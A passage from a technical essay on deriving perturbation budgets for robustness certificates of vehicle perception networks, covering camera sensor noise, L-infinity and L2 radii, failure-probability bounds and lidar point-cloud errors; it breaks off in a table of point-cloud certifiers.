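The engineer can instead measure the noise at the network's input. He or she mounts a real sign in front of the camera, photographs it repeatedly at several light levels and stores the exact values that reach the network after cropping and resizing. If the noise is roughly normal, a hundred repetitions give each value's standard deviation to within about 7%, and a thousand to within about 2%. This captures every processing step, including the denoiser's behaviour at edges. If the exposure control reacts between two photographs,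 the whole image becomes brighter or darker, and this change should not be counted as noise. The measurement holds only for the software the camera was running, so the engineer has to repeat it after an update to the denoiser.

Developers can also define the perturbation set on the raw values, where the noise is independent and the variance formula applies, and certify the pipeline and network together as one function. Simple colour reconstruction is a weighted sum, like many network layers, so a certifier can bound it in the same way. Tone curves are nonlinear but can also be bounded. Denoisers whose weights depend on the image are harder to bound, and so is lossy compression, because it has many rounding steps.

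Certification is easiest when there is no pipeline between the sensor and the network. In *Same Scene, Different Pipeline*, Vijayakumar, Brophy and colleagues (2026) processed raw night-time driving images with 21 pipeline settings and prepared two more versions that skipped the pipeline, one of them with a tone curve. They retrained four object detectors on each version, for a total of 92 models. For single-stage detectors, which find and classify objects in one pass, raw input worked as well as the default pipeline. Raw input is therefore a realistic option at night for detectors of this type, provided they are trained on raw images. The experiment did not involve certification.

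### Figures from real cameras

Koren (2026), in *Image Sensor Noise model for Image System Simulation*, fits a similar model to a single raw photograph of a chart with grey patches of many densities. The noise within a patch includes the fixed pattern, so Koren's formula has a third term:

σ(V) = √(k_dark² + k_shot² · V + k_PRNU² · V²)

V is the signal as a fraction of full scale, and k_PRNU describes the differences in sensitivity between pixels. For a 24-megapixel consumer camera, the fitted values are 0.00016, 0.0055 and 0.0054. These are almost certainly the coefficients themselves, although Koren's table labels them as squares, because squares of that size would mean noise of about 10% of full scale in bright light. On the 8-bit scale, shot noise and fixed pattern each contribute about 1.4/255 at full scale, and together they make 2.0/255. Measuring temporal noise alone would miss half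 of the variance in the brightest areas.

*Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2019) gives a dynamic range of 55 decibels for the MT9V024, a sensor that has been used in commercial driver-assistance systems. The largest signal is therefore about 560 times the faintest detectable one, which means the dark noise is at most about 0.45/255 of full scale. This upper limit is about six times the example sensor's dark noise of 0.08/255. Dynamic range describes only the dark end of the noise curve, so predicting the shot noise also requires the number of electrons at full scale.

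The 55 decibels apply to a single linear exposure. Skorka, Ispasoiu and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of Signal and Noise Metrics of High Dynamic Range Image Sensors* (2024) that automotive sensors mostly run in high-dynamic-range mode, whereas the older noise procedures suit standard mode. In one common form of high-dynamic-range mode, the sensor combines a long exposure for the dark parts of the scene with shorter ones for the bright parts.

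Koren describes the effect on noise as a series of steps. The noise jumps and the signal-to-noise ratio drops at the brightness where the sensor switches to a shorter exposure. Liu and colleagues simulated a camera that combines exposures of 12, 0.12 and 0.012 milliseconds, so its first switch shortens the exposure a hundredfold. Just below that switch, the example sensor would have nearly 10,000 electrons and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. Just above it, the sensor would have only 100 electrons and a ratio of 100/√109, or 9.6. A grey road surface near the switching brightness can therefore be about ten times noisier than a slightly darker one. An engineer who measured the noise at a few brightness levels and drew a smooth curve through them could miss the step.

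Short exposures also cause flicker. Many traffic lights and electronic speed-limit signs use LEDs that switch on and off too quickly for people to notice. If an LED is lit for 2 of every 10 milliseconds, a 1-millisecond exposure falls entirely within the dark phase in 70% of images. The lamp then looks switched off, and its pixels may change by 200 levels from one image to the next. No radius based on sensor noise covers such a change, and including flicker in the noise variance would make that variance misleading. An exposure longer than 8 milliseconds always catches some of the light, but *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* notes that longer exposures increase the risk of motion blur and overexposure.

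### What IEEE 2020 and ISO 15739 measure

IEEE 2020, a standard for the image quality of automotive cameras (IEEE, 2025), defines test methods for attributes including noise, dynamic range, flicker, flare, contrast, geometry, resolution and colour. It lists flicker separately from noise, a distinction that a perturbation budget also needs.

The noise part of IEEE P2020 draws mostly on existing camera standards. Skorka and Romanczyk (2022), in *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics*, explain that it adapts them to fisheye lenses, high-dynamic-range data of 16 to 32 bits, a wider temperature range and near-infrared light. They derive temporal noise, fixed-pattern noise and photon transfer curves from raw videos of test charts. For a car's camera, these results are a better starting point than an EMVA data sheet for one linear exposure at room temperature. But the results describe raw data, so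 the developer still has to follow the noise through the pipeline.

ISO 15739, *Photography — Electronic still-picture imaging — Noise measurements* (2023), specifies how to measure noise in digital still cameras at different signal levels, with separate signal-to-noise ratios for total, temporal and fixed-pattern noise. The temporal figures could help set a budget. The standard also defines visual noise, an estimate of how noisy a picture looks to a person. This measure is unsuitable for a budget for the same reason that a radius based on visibility is.

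EMVA 1288 is becoming an ISO standard, partly to reach users in the automotive industry, according to Wiley Industry News' *Transformation of EMVA 1288 into ISO 24942* (2025). The draft went to a committee ballot in April 2026.

### How sensor noise affects detectors

In *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025), Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon of General Motors measured the noise of an industrial camera with its lens covered, at gains from 0 to 48 decibels. They added Gaussian noise of the measured size to about 41,000 synthetic images of road signs and traffic lights. For each combination of four noise levels and four lens apertures, they trained a small detector five times on different parts of the data. Precision hardly changed up to a gain of 40 decibels and fell only at 48.

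The result suggests that detectors can tolerate a lot of noise if they have trained on it, but the test was milder than real night conditions. A covered lens lets in no light, so the measurement contains no shot noise. At 40 decibels, the camera multiplies the signal by 100, and the example sensor would reach full scale at 100 electrons. Its dark noise would be 7.7/255, but the total noise in a white area would be √109 electrons, or about 27/255. The added noise is therefore probably lower than what a camera produces at that gain in the brighter parts of a picture, which often include the sign.

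Liu and colleagues included shot noise in their simulations, which used parameters of the MT9V024. They trained a separate network for each exposure time and recorded the distance at which the average precision for cars fell to 0.5. In dim scenes, this distance was about 130 m with an exposure of 12 milliseconds and 35 m or less with the shorter exposures. An exposure of 0.12 milliseconds collects a hundredth as many electrons as one of 12 milliseconds, so the signal from most of the scene falls close to the level of the dark noise, and training on such images did not make up for the loss.

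Both experiments measure average precision over many images. This score can stay the same while some signs gain a correct detection and others lose one, so it does not show that noise leaves the output for a particular sign unchanged.

In the pipeline experiment by Vijayakumar and colleagues, changing the gain or the tone curve had a negligible effect on the retrained detectors, while changing the colour saturation lowered one detector's mean average precision by up to 26.2 points and another's by only 2.2. The result for gain is plausible, because gain applied after the sensor multiplies signal and noise equally, leaving their ratio unchanged. But it also changes the noise in digital levels, so if a developer doubles this gain, noise of 1.1/255 becomes 2.2/255, and the radius has to double too, even if the detector performs as well as before.

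## From a noise distribution to a certified radius

Suppose an engineer measures the noise at the network's input and finds that each value has a standard deviation σ of 1.25/255, as in the mid-grey areas of the example sensor. This noise is roughly Gaussian, and a Gaussian distribution has no maximum. A single value rarely strays more than five standard deviations from its mean, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this happens in about one frame in twelve. No useful radius covers all of the noise, so the engineer has to choose one that covers it with a stated probability, called the coverage.

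One choice is to let one frame in a million fall outside the perturbation set. At 30 frames per second, this happens about once every nine hours of driving.

### The L-infinity radius

A noisy frame leaves an L-infinity set if at least one of its d values deviates by more than ε. The probability of this is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual values, a rule known as the union bound:

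P(frame outside the set) ≤ 2d · (1 − Φ(ε/σ))

Here 1 − Φ(k) is the chance that a value exceeds its mean by more than k standard deviations. The factor 2 accounts for deviations in both directions. Setting the right-hand side equal to the allowed probability p and solving for ε gives

ε = k · σ, with k = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/(2d))

For p = 10⁻⁶ and d = 150,528, the probability that any given value exceeds its limit can be at most 6.6 × 10⁻¹². The multiplier k is then about 6.9, and the L-infinity radius is about 8.6/255.

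This is very close to the conventional 8/255, but only by coincidence, since a sensor with half the noise would need a radius of 4.3/255. The radius depends much less on the allowed probability. Lowering that probability from one frame in a million to one in a billion increases the radius only from 8.6/255 to 9.7/255.

The union bound holds even if the errors of different pixels are correlated, but the multiplier of 6.9 assumes that the noise is still Gaussian 6.9 standard deviations from the mean. A thousand photographs of this size contain only enough readings to check the shape out to about 5.8 standard deviations. Some pixels in real sensors also jump between two levels as a defect in a transistor traps and releases an electron, so they produce large deviations far more often than Gaussian noise would. With no assumption about the shape, the best general bound (Chebyshev's inequality)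 gives a multiplier of about 388,000, which is too large to be useful.

### The L2 radius

The squared L2 length of the noise is the sum of d squared errors, each of which averages σ². The sum therefore averages d · σ², and the typical length is

σ · √d

If the errors are independent, the length of the noise hardly varies from frame to frame, because larger and smaller errors balance out over many values. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) picture the noisy copies of an image as points close to the surface of a sphere centered on the image, with this length as its radius. For the 224 × 224 image, √d is 388 and the length is about 1.9. The longest noise in a million frames is only about 1% longer.

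The L2 radius depends strongly on resolution. A 1920 by 1080 image has 41 times as many values as a 224 by 224 image, so the same noise has an L2 norm of about 12, while the L-infinity radius grows only to 9.2/255.

Certificates this large are hard to obtain. With randomized smoothing, Cohen and colleagues classified 49% of ImageNet images correctly with a certified L2 radius of at least 0.5, and 19% at a radius of 2.0, which would just cover the noise in the 224 × 224 image. They also argue that higher-resolution images stay recognisable under more noise per value, so the certified radius can grow with resolution. This helps with the larger image, but nobody has shown that it suffices for a radius of 12.

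### A second photograph of the same scene

These radii are correct if the image at the centre of the certificate is free of noise, but a recorded image is noisy. If s is the image the camera would record without noise, two photographs are s + n₁ and s + n₂, and they differ by n₂ − n₁. The variances of independent errors add, so each value of the difference has a standard deviation of √2 · σ. A certificate around the first photograph therefore needs a radius 1.41 times as large to cover the second.

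| Image | L-infinity radius around a noise-free image | L-infinity radius around a photograph | L2 length around a noise-free image | L2 length around a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road sign, 30 × 30 | 7.8/255 | 11.1/255 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 224 × 224 | 8.6/255 | 12.1/255 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 1920 × 1080 | 9.2/255 | 13.0/255 | 12 | 17 |

With the smaller radius of 8.6/255, the set around a 224 × 224 photograph contains the noise-free image in all but one case in a million. When it does, the certificate shows that the network gave the same answer it would have given without noise. The certificate does not cover the next frame.

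In a laboratory, the engineer can average 100 photographs of a stationary scene. The average has a tenth of the noise of a single photograph, so the radius needs to be only 0.5% larger than for a perfect reference. A moving car gets only one photograph of each view, so a certificate computed on the road needs a radius 1.41 times as large as for a perfect reference to cover a repeat photograph.

### A separate width for each pixel

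On the example sensor's linear scale, 6.9 standard deviations are about 1 level in a nearly black area and 18 levels in a white one. A single ε for the whole image therefore has to be 18/255, about 18 times what the dark pixels require.

The engineer can instead give each value its own width, εᵢ = k · σᵢ. The multiplier k stays the same because every value still has the same chance of exceeding its limit. The result is a box with sides of different lengths. L-infinity verifiers accept such boxes, as in the MetaRoom benchmark.

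For the darkest pixels, with a mean of 20 electrons, the distribution has a longer upper tail than a Gaussian. The upper limit must therefore be about 7.9 standard deviations above the mean, at 62 electrons, to keep the same chance of being exceeded. The tone curve also bends sharply here, so multiplying the noise by the curve's slope gives a poor estimate of the width. Applying the curve to both limits is more accurate. This puts the mean at level 15, the upper limit at level 25 and the lower limit at level 0, so the box extends 10 levels upwards and 15 downwards.

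### The noise along a single direction

An L2 certificate of 0.5 covers the noise in the small road-sign image, even for a second photograph, but practically none of the noise in the 224 × 224 image. In the larger image, the noise has a length of about 1.9 in almost every frame, and the probability that it is shorter than 0.5 is below 10⁻⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰. A network with this certificate may still tolerate the noise easily, because most of the noise lies in directions that don't affect the output.

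A linear classifier with two classes shows why. It computes w · x + b, where w is a list of weights, and chooses the class by the sign of the result. The images at which the sign changes form a flat boundary, at a distance of r = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖ from the image x, where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of w. Noise n changes the result by w · n, a weighted sum of independent errors with a standard deviation of σ · ‖w‖. Dividing by ‖w‖ gives the movement towards or away from the boundary, which has a standard deviation of just σ, however many values the image has. The rest of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary. The probability that noise changes the class is therefore

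Φ(−r/σ)

With r = 0.5 and σ = 1.25/255, the boundary is 102 standard deviations away, and the noise will never reach it in practice. For a failure probability of one in a million, r needs to be only 4.75σ, or 0.023, which is about 80 times smaller than the 1.9 needed to cover the noise.

The same formula predicts the distance to the nearest error. In an example from Ford and colleagues, a linear classifier fails on 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.1. Its decision boundary is then 0.23 from the original image, whereas a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. Ford and colleagues also used an attack to search for the nearest error in several neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most test images, the distance they found was close to the linear prediction.

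One exception was an ImageNet photograph for which the formula predicted the nearest error of a particular class at a distance of 0.246. The attack found an error of that class at 0.189, but an attack that could aim for any class found one at 0.024. The nearest error can thus be much closer than one would predict from the failure rate under noise.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for every classifier, linear or not. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. A car's photographs are such copies, so if the example sensor's noise makes a network fail on one photograph in a million, at least half of the photographs lie within 0.023 of an error. No certifier could certify more than half of them at a larger L2 radius. Certifying half of them at 1.9 would require a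 failure rate below 10⁻³²⁰⁰⁰. Requiring an L2 certificate to cover the noise is therefore unreasonably strict at this resolution.

### The square root of d in theory and experiment

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied how far an image can move in a random direction before its class changes. For linear classifiers, they proved that this distance is √d times the distance to the nearest boundary, up to a constant factor and with high probability. For the 224 × 224 image, √d is about 388. They extended the result to networks with curved boundaries, if the curvature is small enough.

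They also considered an intermediate case, in which an attacker chooses the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions. The ratio is then √(d/m). If the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions, the ratio falls to 10, so noise with even a small adversarial component is much more dangerous than pure noise.

The experiments used four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The measured ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one, which is good agreement, but the smallest subspaces tested had a hundredth of the full number of dimensions. Purely random noise corresponds to a single dimension, where the curvature condition is much stricter. Fawzi and colleagues say that curvature is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and they supported the condition mainly with plots of two-dimensional slices. Their theory explains why networks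 tolerate noise, but it can't serve as a certificate for a particular network.

The ratio also depends on the noise being spread over many directions. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the theory to Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlations. If the noise has the covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, the ratio is about

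‖w‖ / ‖√Σ · w‖

For independent noise of equal size, this equals √d. It shrinks if the noise is concentrated in directions to which the classifier is sensitive.

Suppose the example sensor's noise shifts all 672 values in a row of the image together, by a random amount with the same σ as before. For a linear classifier that responds to the average brightness of one row, the noise then has a standard deviation of σ · √672, about 0.13 instead of 0.005. If the classifier's boundary is 0.1 away, independent noise would almost never change the class, but row noise would change it in about 22% of frames. The standard deviation of each value is the same in both cases, so an engineer who measured only that would miss the difference.

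### Certificates of failure probability

One can also bound the probability that noise changes the output, instead of covering the noise with a set. The simplest way is to draw noisy copies of an image and count the failures, but this is slow when failures are rare. A network that fails on one noisy copy in a billion will usually not fail on any of a hundred million copies.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted multi-level splitting, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. Their program typically draws 10,000 inputs from the noise distribution and calculates how close each one is to a failure, for example by measuring the winning score's lead over the next best. It keeps the tenth with the smallest leads and duplicates them to get back to 10,000. It then moves each copy in small random steps that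 preserve the noise distribution, rejecting any step that raises the lead above the largest one in the tenth it kept. Each round reduces the estimated probability by a factor of ten, so if failures become common after nine rounds, the estimate is about one in a billion.

The test network has six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. It is small enough that formal verification had settled all 500 properties in the test, of which 172 had counterexamples. Multi-level splitting found a counterexample for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs took about three minutes per property and missed eight. Multi-level splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters.

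However, its result is an estimate without a proven margin of error. If the program reaches a preset minimum probability without finding a failure, it reports zero, even though its random steps may have missed a small region of failures. The experiments used uniform noise, so an engineer would have to substitute the sensor's own distribution, which the method permits.

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) derives a bound on the probability from a deterministic certifier. Many certifiers construct a linear function of the input that is a lower bound on the winning class's lead over another class within a given box. If the input noise is Gaussian, the function's value is Gaussian too, and its mean and standard deviation are easy to calculate. If the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.4, for example, the function falls below zero with probability Φ(−5), about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The calculation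 works with any covariance matrix, so the engineer can include correlations measured from the camera.

The linear function is valid only inside the box, and Gaussian noise can leave it. Weng and colleagues limit the standard deviation to a third of the box's half-width so that 99.7% of the distribution lies inside, but that figure holds only for a single value. Even an MNIST image, with 784 values, would leave the box in about 88% of cases if the noise were independent and at this limit. A sound version would use a box with a half-width of 6.9 standard deviations for the 224 × 224 image and add the one-in-a-million chance of leaving it to the failure probability. For a road-sign classifier with 42 other classes, each with the figures above, the total failure probability would be at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

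The gain over a worst-case certificate shrinks as networks get larger. In tests with bounded independent noise, accepting a failure probability of 0.01% increased the certified L-infinity radius by up to 78.9% for small MNIST networks. The best increases for the two CIFAR-10 networks were 15.8% and 10.6%. The 15.8% increase raised the radius from 0.00228 to 0.00264, which is still below the example sensor's standard deviation of 0.0049. The linear functions become looser with every layer, and knowing the noise distribution does not compensate for that.

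In *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) avoid the linear functions by running the network on randomly drawn noisy inputs and recording the smallest lead of the correct class over one other class. If this lead is not negative and there are enough samples, the probability of confusing the two classes is below a chosen limit, with a stated confidence. For a limit of 0.1% and a confidence of 99.999%, about 25,000 samples are enough, regardless of the network's size. The method works for any noise distribution and, unlike multi-level splitting, has a proven guarantee.

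For an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, this gave the following average L-infinity radii:

| Method | Permitted failure probability | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case certificate | 0 | 0.0096 |
| PROVEN | 0.1% | 0.0129 |
| Sampling | 0.1% | 0.569 |

The network therefore tolerates random noise over a far wider range than the worst-case certificate covers. The PROVEN and sampled radii differ partly because the linear functions are loose. For linear classifiers, where these functions are exact, PROVEN reached 60% to 64% of the sampled radius. Each test considered only one other class, chosen at random, so the radii do not cover confusion with all nine other digits. A developer would have to repeat the check for each class or count any wrong answer as a failure.

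Networks that output a number need a different kind of bound. *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (2020) uses samples to find a region that contains the output with high probability, then checks whether that region lies within the set of safe outputs. For a small network with two outputs, 291 samples were enough to find an ellipse that, with 99.999% confidence, contains at least 90% of outputs.

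The choice of region can affect whether a certificate is obtained. In a second example, the smallest disc around the sampled outputs extended beyond the safe limit, although the network could never produce an unsafe output. A disc chosen with the safe limit in mind stayed within that limit and gave the certificate. For a lane-centre network, the safe outputs would be those within the tolerance Δ of the original output.

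In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) measure the effect of Gaussian noise on a whole data set. They repeatedly add noise to all the inputs, calculate the mean squared error each time, and set θ to the value that the error stays below in 95% of repetitions. For classifiers, they use the squared error of the predicted class probabilities. They repeat this at increasing noise levels to get a curve of θ against σ.

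They tested five data sets. On MNIST, with noise on every pixel, θ reached twice the noise-free error at σ = 0.15. On a set of heart-disease records, θ was slightly below twice the noise-free error at σ = 1. These σ values are fractions of each input's spread across the data, so an engineer would have to convert them before comparing them with a camera's noise.

The curves are useful for finding the noise level at which a network's performance starts to deteriorate. However, θ is an average over many images, so it can be low even when the network misclassifies a few signs in most noisy frames. θ can also rise when the network becomes less confident without changing its predicted class. θ is therefore weaker evidence about a particular sign than the sampling bound.

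### Randomized smoothing at the sensor's noise level

Randomized smoothing already produces an upper bound on failure probability as an intermediate result. This bound, 1 − pA, limits how often the original network picks a class other than the winning one on noisy copies of the input. If the engineer sets σ to the sensor's value instead of tuning it, pA describes how the original network behaves under sensor noise, so the car doesn't need to run the smoothed classifier and its slow vote.

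Suppose the engineer takes a nearly noise-free picture of an 80 km/h sign and adds noise with σ = 1.25/255 to 100,000 copies, and the network reads all of them correctly. With the settings of Cohen and colleagues, pA is then about 0.99993, so sensor noise causes an error in at most about 7 frames in 100,000, with 99.9% confidence. This is strong evidence that the network can handle sensor noise on this picture, even though the certified L2 radius from the same run is only 3.8σ, or 0.019, which looks too small to be useful.

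The formula for the smoothing radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), is the linear-classifier formula solved for distance. Cohen and colleagues show that this radius equals the distance to the boundary for a two-class linear classifier.

Training can use more noise than the sensor produces. When Nandi and colleagues smoothed their network with less noise than they had used in training, its accuracy rose from 45.9% to 47.0%. Training with a safety margin and then estimating pA at the measured noise level is therefore sensible.

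Unlike the smoothing radius, the failure bound doesn't require independent Gaussian noise of equal size in every value, so the engineer can give each pixel its own σᵢ, add measured correlations or use real photographs instead of simulated noise. At 30 frames per second, a camera takes 100,000 photographs of a mounted sign in about an hour. These photographs include the correlations and outliers that the sensor and its processing produce, but the light and temperature must stay constant, and the result holds only for those conditions. If the engineer instead adds simulated noise to a single photograph, every copy also contains that photograph's own noise, so the copies don't accurately simulate a second photograph.

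### When a worst-case certificate is still worth having

For well-measured sensor noise, a bound on the failure probability is usually the better evidence because it concerns the event that matters and works for large networks. But the bound is only as reliable as the noise distribution it assumes.

A worst-case certificate is safer when the correlations are unknown. The box of 6.9 standard deviations covers both row noise and independent noise, because the union bound holds however the errors are correlated. Simulating independent noise would not reveal the danger from correlated errors, as the row example shows. Correlations are especially hard to model after denoising. If the engineer can't collect enough real photographs from a pipeline that denoises, a box is a reasonable fallback, provided its widths are measured at the network's input.

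The certificate also assumes nothing about the noise distribution, so it remains valid if the noise has heavier tails than expected. A new measurement changes only the coverage, which the engineer can recalculate without running the verifier again. If one frame in a thousand leaves the box instead of one in a million, the certificate still covers the other 999. By contrast, a failure probability calculated for Gaussian noise has to be recalculated from the start. Neither kind of evidence covers a deviation that is both outside the box and absent from the measurements.

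The failure probability is almost irrelevant when there is an attacker. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable in this case, because the distance to the nearest counterexample can matter more than how common counterexamples are. A developer who has to consider attacks therefore needs a worst-case certificate. Its radius should be based on what the attacker can change, which the camera's noise does not determine.

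## Lidar noise as limits on how points move, vanish or appear

Many automated vehicles also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its output is a point cloud, a list of points in space with coordinates in metres. Noise can move these points, remove them or add points where there is nothing, whereas camera noise can only change the values of a fixed number of pixels. A perturbation budget for lidar has to limit all three kinds of error.

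### From a light pulse to a point

*Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) describes an automotive lidar as two modules. The ranging module times each pulse's trip to the target and back, and the imaging module scans the directions in the field of view. If the echo arrives after a time t, the distance is

r = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A timing error of 0.13 nanoseconds changes the distance by 2 cm. For a beam with azimuth α and elevation β, the lidar reports a point at

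(x, y, z) = r · (cos β · cos α, cos β · sin α, sin β)

An error in r moves the point along the beam, while an error in one of the angles moves it across the beam by a distance proportional to r.

ISO/DIS 13228, a draft standard for automotive lidars, defines tests for two kinds of measurement error (ISO, 2026). It calls the standard deviation of repeated measurements "precision" and the difference between their average and the true value "trueness".

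| Error | Term in the ISO draft | Effect on the point cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Range noise | Range precision | Each point moves at random along its beam |
| Angular error | Angular precision and trueness | Points move across their beams, more so at long range |
| Shared range offset | Range trueness | Many points move the same distance along their beams |
| Missing returns | Probability of detection | Points vanish |
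| False returns | Interstitial points, blooming, ghost points | Points appear where there is no surface |

An interstitial point appears between two surfaces when one beam hits both the edge of the nearer surface and the farther surface. Blooming surrounds a highly reflective target, such as a traffic sign, with extra points. Ghost points come from effects inside the lidar or from light that reaches it by an indirect path. They stay in place over time, so repeating the measurement does not expose them as errors.

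### Measured errors of automotive lidars

In *Toward open benchmark tests for automotive lidars, year 1*, Jeffries, Bos and colleagues tested eight lidars on a child-sized target that reflects 10% of the light, at distances from 5 to 200 m. According to SPIE's *Can you see me?*, precision was generally between 2 and 3 cm, as the manufacturers had advertised. But no lidar detected the target more than a few times beyond 50 m, despite claimed maximum ranges of 100 or 200 m. A strong reflector next to the target could make detection worse. For dark objects at long range, missing returns are therefore a bigger problem than range noise.

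Sunlight makes weak echoes harder to detect. *Development of High-Fidelity Automotive LiDAR Sensor Model with Standardized Interfaces* describes a test in 8,000 lux of daylight, where a lidar detected a 10% reflective plate only up to 30 m. Noise from the sun and the detector masked the weak echoes, and the points did not show the plate's exact size. The detection range would probably be shorter in full sun. The ISO draft recommends 75,000 to 100,000 lux for its range tests, roughly ten times as much light as in this test.

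For a target larger than the laser spot, echo strength is proportional to the target's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance. If a lidar loses a target with 10% reflectivity at 30 m, it should lose one with 40% reflectivity at about 60 m. *Automotive Lidar Modelling Approach Based on Material Properties and Lidar Capabilities* turns this relationship into a curve of the lowest reflectivity that a lidar can detect at each distance. Engineers can derive the curve from data sheets and use it to predict which surfaces may vanish from the point cloud.

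The curve applies to matt surfaces. *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) reports a test in which a lidar received only one point from the front of a car without a number plate at 30 to 50 m, although it could detect a person up to 64 m away. The car probably reflected the light away like a mirror, so nearly all of an object's points can vanish together.

Range error also depends on the angle at which the beam meets the surface. *Lidar Measurement Bias Estimation via Return Waveform Modelling* (2018) cites earlier work in which a target seemed to move away from the lidar as it was tilted further from perpendicular to the beam. A beam 10 cm wide hitting a surface tilted by 60 degrees covers a depth of 17 cm, spreading the echo out in time. The ISO draft's range tests use a target perpendicular to the beam, so they do not capture this effect. A developer should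 add tilted targets, because lidar beams hit the road and the sides of cars at shallow angles.

Data sheets usually give one accuracy figure for all distances. *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) lists a typical accuracy of ±2 cm for one lidar and ±3 cm for another, the VLP-16. *Enhancing Off-Road Topography Estimation by Fusing LIDAR and Stereo Camera Data* points out that such a figure averages over the whole range and hides how the error grows with distance. The developer also has to find out whether "±3 cm" means one standard deviation or a limit on the error.

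Temperature can shift all the distances together. If the electronics become 0.1 nanoseconds slower as they warm up, every point appears 1.5 cm farther away. The RS-LiDAR study tested for temperature drift and for differences between the 16 laser beams, because each beam can have its own offset. The ISO draft specifies outside temperatures from −40 to 85 °C for its range tests. A budget needs values from the lowest and highest temperatures in which the vehicle will operate.

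A car's movement is a further source of lidar error. At 30 m/s and ten scans per second, the car travels 3 m during one scan, so software has to correct the position of each point. Stationary tests do not show errors in this correction. *Benchmarking of Various LiDAR Sensors for Use in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Schulte-Tigges, Förster and colleagues, 2022) therefore also reports tests of six lidars on a car driving towards the target.

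Test standards do not specify which errors are acceptable. DIN SAE SPEC 91471 covers point-cloud accuracy and precision but sets no functional safety requirements. DIN's *Test methods for LiDAR Performance in adverse conditions* (2026) adds tests for conditions such as fog and rain, which need their own parameters.

### A limit for each point

Suppose a lidar receives 1,000 points from a car, with Gaussian range noise of 2 cm, and the developer accepts one scan in a million in which some point exceeds its limit. By the union bound, each point may exceed the limit in either direction with a probability of 10⁻⁶/2,000, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This corresponds to 6.1 standard deviations, so the limit is

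6.1 × 2 cm ≈ 12 cm

along the beam. The number of points hardly matters. The limit would be 11.5 cm for 100 points and 12.9 cm for 10,000. As with photographs, a certificate around a recorded scan needs √2 times as much to cover a second scan, or about 17 cm.

If the beam's direction is wrong by at most 0.05 degrees, a point 50 m away moves across the beam by up to

50 m × 0.00087 ≈ 4.4 cm

where 0.00087 is 0.05 degrees in radians. At 10 m, the same error moves the point by less than 1 cm. But if 0.05 degrees is the standard deviation of independent errors, the limit at 50 m has to be about 27 cm, which is more than the limit along the beam.

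Certificates for point clouds often let each point move within a sphere or a cube. With a sphere of radius 12 cm, the points on the left and right edges of a car's rear can each move 12 cm outwards, making the car appear 24 cm wider. Range noise moves points only towards or away from the lidar, so it makes the rear of a car directly ahead look rougher without changing its outline.

*Performance Evaluation of MEMS-Based Automotive LiDAR Sensor and Its Simulation Model* reports that a lidar measured a car 12 m away as 1.74 m wide and 1.22 m high, when the true values were 1.76 m and 1.25 m. These errors of 2 to 3 cm come partly from the gaps between neighbouring beams.

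A segment along the beam is therefore a better description. If pᵢ is a point and uᵢ is the direction of its beam, as a vector of length 1, the perturbed point is

pᵢ′ = pᵢ + tᵢ · uᵢ, with |tᵢ| ≤ 12 cm

The set has 1,000 free parameters, compared with 3,000 if each point could move within a sphere or cube. The formula is linear in tᵢ, so a certifier can treat it as an extra layer in front of the network. At long range, the developer has to add two small parameters per point to account for angular errors, and each segment becomes a thin rod.

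### An offset that many points share

An offset common to all points adds a single parameter b to the formula:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ + (tᵢ + b) · uᵢ

The developer could instead widen every point's limit to cover the offset. With an offset of up to 3 cm, each point could then move up to 15 cm independently. This also lets neighbouring points move apart by an additional 6 cm, which a shared offset cannot cause, so the certificate requires the network to withstand a rougher surface than the lidar produces.

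Treating a shared offset as part of the random noise makes the budget too small for some networks. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a car by averaging 1,000 points. Independent noise of 2 cm shifts the average by only 2/√1,000, or 0.06 cm, whereas a shared offset of 3 cm shifts it by the full 3 cm, about 50 times as much. Row noise in a camera is dangerous for the same reason. If each laser beam has its own offset, a 16-beam lidar adds 16 parameters, one per beam. If the lidar is mounted crookedly on the vehicle, all the points rotate together, which is a matter of calibration.

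### What certificates for point-cloud networks cover

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) presents 3DCertify, which it describes as the first verifier for networks that classify point clouds. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) certifies how many points can change. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) applies randomized smoothing to rotations and deformations. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) introduces FreqCert, which limits the total movement of all points.

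| Method | Errors covered | Example of a certified size | How the size was chosen | Data |
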